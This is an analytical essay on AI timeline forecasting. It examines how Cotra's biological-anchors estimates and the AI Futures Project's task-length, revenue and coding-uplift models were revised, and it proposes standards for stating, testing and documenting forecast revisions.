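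Other readers found it odd that her new probabilities put 10% on the years up to 2026 but only 5% on the four years after that. Cotra agreed that the 10% now seemed a bit too high and said she was tempted to move it to 2027 or 2028, though an intuition like that could change from day to day. She also acknowledged social pressure in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier work look less reasonable, which was a reason to revise too little. But she was also pushed toward earlier dates, because most of her friends expected AI soon and critics constantly told her that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

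### Replacing the brain with task lengths

AI Futures Project stopped using the brain because its members thought that by 2025 the trend in AI's abilities was better evidence about the compute requirement than any comparison with biology. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* starts from METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AIs can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a task takes a skilled person. The group extends the trend to the length at which it thinks an AI could replace a company's entire programming staff, and then works out how much effective compute corresponds to that length.

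The new method uses much more data, but it still depends on a guess, now about task length instead of the brain. Nobody knows what task length is enough. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group, asked whether it would take a month at 80% reliability or a hundred years. A hundred years of work is about 1,200 times as long as a month, or roughly ten doublings. At the recent pace of about one doubling every four months, the choice moves the date by about three and a half years.

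Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) also picks a task horizon of one month at 80% reliability as the point where AI might start to speed up AI research substantially. With the horizon doubling every 170 days, that point was four years away. Choosing a horizon of one year instead would have added about 20 months.

The shape of the trend matters just as much. Kokotajlo expects each doubling of the task length AI can handle to take less effective compute than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have no finite limit on task length. If he assumes steady doublings and changes nothing else, his forecast for full automation of programming moves from 2029 to 2034. If he also uses the faster recent doubling time, the forecast becomes 2030.

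METR won't be able to settle this for long, because building longer tasks and timing people on them costs far more. In December 2025 Kokotajlo worried that METR would basically have given up measuring by 2027. In May 2026 METR said its results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A working month is about ten times as long, so the extrapolation now has to cover a range that nobody can measure reliably.

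### What changed between the two models

The December 2025 model replaced the one behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the group had published that April. The headline milestone in April was a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as a company's programmers would be if all of them matched the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies each. With median settings, the date for it moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The group explained where the five years came from:

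| Change | Delay | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Task lengths at 80% reliability grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years | New data |
| Other adjustments, mostly to how task lengths will grow | About 0.4 years | Judgement |
| Early AI speeds up research less, and research gets harder | About 2 years | Corrected assumptions, including a bug |
| Compute and staff will grow more slowly | About 1 year | New projection |
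| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year | Addition to the model |

Only about an eighth of the five-year delay came directly from new measurements of what AI could do, so the delay was mostly not a sign that AI had fallen short of expectations. Even that eighth is debatable, because the group, as it noted, left out Claude Opus 4.5's good results at 50% reliability.

Eli Lifland, another co-author, chose a later date than the new model gave because he expected it to contain mistakes too. He had done the same with the old model, choosing 2030 when it gave December 2028, and he later thought 2030 was closer to the truth. The possibility of unknown mistakes is a good reason to distrust a model's exact output, but it doesn't always justify a later date, since such mistakes can also make a forecast too late.

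*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, changed the method again. The group conceded that it was unclear what task length corresponds to automated programming, or whether any finite length does. It added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

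A simple version of the second method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's best guesses were a current uplift of 2×, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20× when AI can replace the programmers. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

Here the required level matters less than it did for task length. Raising it from 20× to 32×, the full model's median, adds less than four months. But the present uplift is much harder to measure than a task length. Kokotajlo treated 1.04×, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound, while responses to a survey of Anthropic employees averaged 4×. Starting from 1.04× gives a wait of about 44 months, and starting from 4× gives about 13. The doubling time also relies on such surveys, adjusted according to what he and his colleagues thought was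 plausible.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the methods are less independent than he suggests, because he chose the settings for all three and each feeds into the same model of how compute and research will grow. The group acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They had tried not to look at the results first, although Lifland had looked at one set.

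### How far an argument should move a forecast

Since so much of these revisions came from rethinking, it matters how much an argument alone should change a forecaster's estimate. Two people debated this in the comments on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a post in which Yudkowsky invited people to correct his account of Open Philanthropy. One of them considered biological anchors a bad way to forecast AI, but better than any other that had been tried. He argued that someone who starts with no real opinion can reasonably make a large change after hearing even a rough argument, provided it has some connection to reality.

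The other replied that people can produce a crazy argument for any date. We are therefore about as likely to hear one for 2050 whether or not AI arrives then, so hearing it should barely change our forecast. A detailed model adds one more hypothesis, and if that hypothesis is unlikely, the overall forecast changes little.

The first commenter accepted this reasoning but denied that the anchors were that bad. He thought there was a medium chance that they were a generally good framework whose details would need to change. They still disagreed about how likely the framework is to be right, and more careful calculation within it can't settle that. Cotra gives each of her six anchors a weight, but her range of dates is too narrow unless she also allows enough for the chance that the whole approach is wrong.

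### Forecasts that are always thirty years away

Yudkowsky suspects that Cotra's median date for AI has nothing to do with her evidence. He cites a remark by Charles Platt, often called Platt's law, that people always predict AI is about 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report pointed to about 2050. Yudkowsky expects that two years before the world ends, somebody will publish another estimate based on biology that still puts AI 30 years away.

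Dated forecasts don't fit the law very well:

| Forecast | Made in | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, for the imitation game | 1950 | About 2000 | 50 |
| Kurzweil and Legg | About 2000 | Late 2020s | 25–30 |
| Cotra | 2020 | About 2050 | 30 |
| Cotra | 2022 | 2040 | 18 |
| AI academics, asked in two ways | 2023 | 2047 or 2116 | 24 or 93 |
| Kokotajlo, for an AI that replaces AI researchers | 2025 | 2031 | 6 |

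Moravec doesn't fit the law on either reading of his books. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* says he predicted 2010 in 1988 and 2040 in 1999, which is 22 and 41 years ahead, but by his own account in 1998, both predictions were forty years ahead. Cotra moved her date ten years earlier within two years. Kokotajlo got about 2030 when he put his own numbers into her spreadsheet, and years later his dates were still close to that. The academics' answers in 2023 depended far more on the definition of AI than on any habit of saying 30 years.

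These are a few well-known forecasts of different milestones, so they can't show how people usually forecast. A fair test would need a complete list of forecasts from each period, including forgotten ones, all using the same definition of the milestone. But a law that is supposed to hold always should have fit even these few forecasts better.

A forecast that AI is 30 years away can rationally stay the same every year. Someone who thinks AI has a constant 2.3% chance of arriving each year will always have a median forecast of 30 years. This reasoning doesn't apply to forecasts based on compute, because companies get closer to the requirement every year. If the forecaster spreads probability evenly over the remaining orders of magnitude and compute grows steadily, each year without AI should make the median date about half a year later. If the date moves a full year later every year, the forecaster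 must also be raising the requirement or expecting slower growth, and should say which.

In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy answers that a sound method might have given an estimate of 2050 whenever anyone used it. *Bio Anchors*, a wiki page about the debate, quotes the spokesman as adding that Cotra's report tries to show this for earlier years. Yudkowsky replies that people keep trying such methods and the methods have never worked.

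This would be a good answer if it were true, because a forecast that stays at 2050 as the years pass is the opposite of Platt's law. But Schneider-Joseph's criticism of the comparison with kidneys and leaves casts doubt on it. If he is right, someone who used that comparison in 2000 would have put the requirement for 2020 two to three orders of magnitude below Cotra's. Each order of magnitude takes about two and a half years to cross in her model, so the forecast date would have been five to eight years earlier. That is still roughly 2050, but only because her model isn't very sensitive to the requirement, and the earlier forecaster would also have had to foresee the growth in spending.

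### Standards for a revision

A revised forecast should be about the same event as the old one, or give figures for both events. Cotra's revision does neither, since she changed the bar for what counts as the event and the date together. She could have used the new evidence to give one median for the old bar and another for the new one. Reporting only a median can also mislead people. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, gave only the change in her median, and a reader asked him to add the 15% chance by 2030 in case people concluded that they were safe until 2040.

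Newspapers made a worse mistake with AI Futures Project's forecasts. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, several compared the group's old most likely year with a new median and reported a delay. The median is usually later than the most likely year in such forecasts, because AI could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive in the past. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed the old medians or the new most likely year very prominently.

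A forecast should also state its assumptions. The group hadn't agreed on whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members assumed they didn't. Since August 2026, its dates have assumed progress "as fast as is technically feasible". This assumption is clear, but it makes the forecast harder to test. If governments or companies slow down and AI arrives late, nobody will know when it would have arrived without the slowdown. A commenter had warned Cotra about this in 2022. If regulation delays AI by 20 years, a forecast that leaves regulation out has missed the most important factor, even if the omission is clearly stated.

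Authors should mark which inputs they measured and which they guessed, and give a range for each guess. Cotra did the first part. *What Happened With Bio Anchors* quotes her warning that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress, the input that later proved wrong, but she still treated the rate of progress as known in her calculation.

It helps to write down in advance which observations would change an estimate, and in which direction. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would move towards earlier dates if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026 or if task lengths kept growing at the current pace, and towards later dates if revenue only doubled. By August the group was using revenue growth of five to seven times a year, and its dates had moved slightly earlier, as he had said they should. If he had not decided beforehand how to interpret revenue growth, he could have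 dismissed it as a bubble.

Cotra and her commenter had made no such commitment before the DeepMind result came out, and afterwards they disagreed about which way it should move the estimate. Byrnes's correction on memory is a less obvious case. He left his probabilities unchanged because he had already allowed for error, but he hadn't said beforehand how large an error he was allowing for.

Kokotajlo broke a related rule in the same post. He had private information that pointed to earlier dates, and he expected to revise his estimate that way once he knew more. If he expected this on balance, he should have revised it immediately. A forecaster can expect a median date to move later as uneventful years pass, but shouldn't expect the probability of AI by a fixed year to rise or fall on balance.

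Forecasters should test a new method on past dates before relying on it for future ones. One reader suggested that Cotra build her model from what people knew in 2018 and see whether it predicted 2020, much as data scientists hold back part of their data for testing. The commenter who defended the anchors proposed a similar check on the comparison with nature. Researchers would first have to decide which measures count, and explain why they should compare the size of a brain with the size of a network rather than the training of each. They could then add more artefacts and repeat the comparison with the technology of 1950 and 2000. At each date, the gap between technology and nature should be about the same across different fields, even if it shrinks over time. He thought this would take a lot of work, and that the same people would be more useful building better models of how AI speeds up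 research.

AI Futures Project does something like this by comparing *AI 2027* with events as they happen. By August 2026, it judged that progress was at about 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. But it had dropped some expired predictions from the comparison, and it wondered whether it should have chosen a different measure of public attention to AI, its largest miss. A better measure may well exist, but replacing one after a miss makes a forecast look more accurate than it was, so the original should stay in the score next to its replacement.

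Finally, authors should record why they made each change and how much it moved the result. The group's account of its five-year delay is the best example, because readers can accept the bug fix, doubt the new compute projection and work out their own date. Cotra ranked the reasons for her ten-year shift but didn't say how much each contributed, so readers can't separate the effect of the lower bar from the effect of the evidence.
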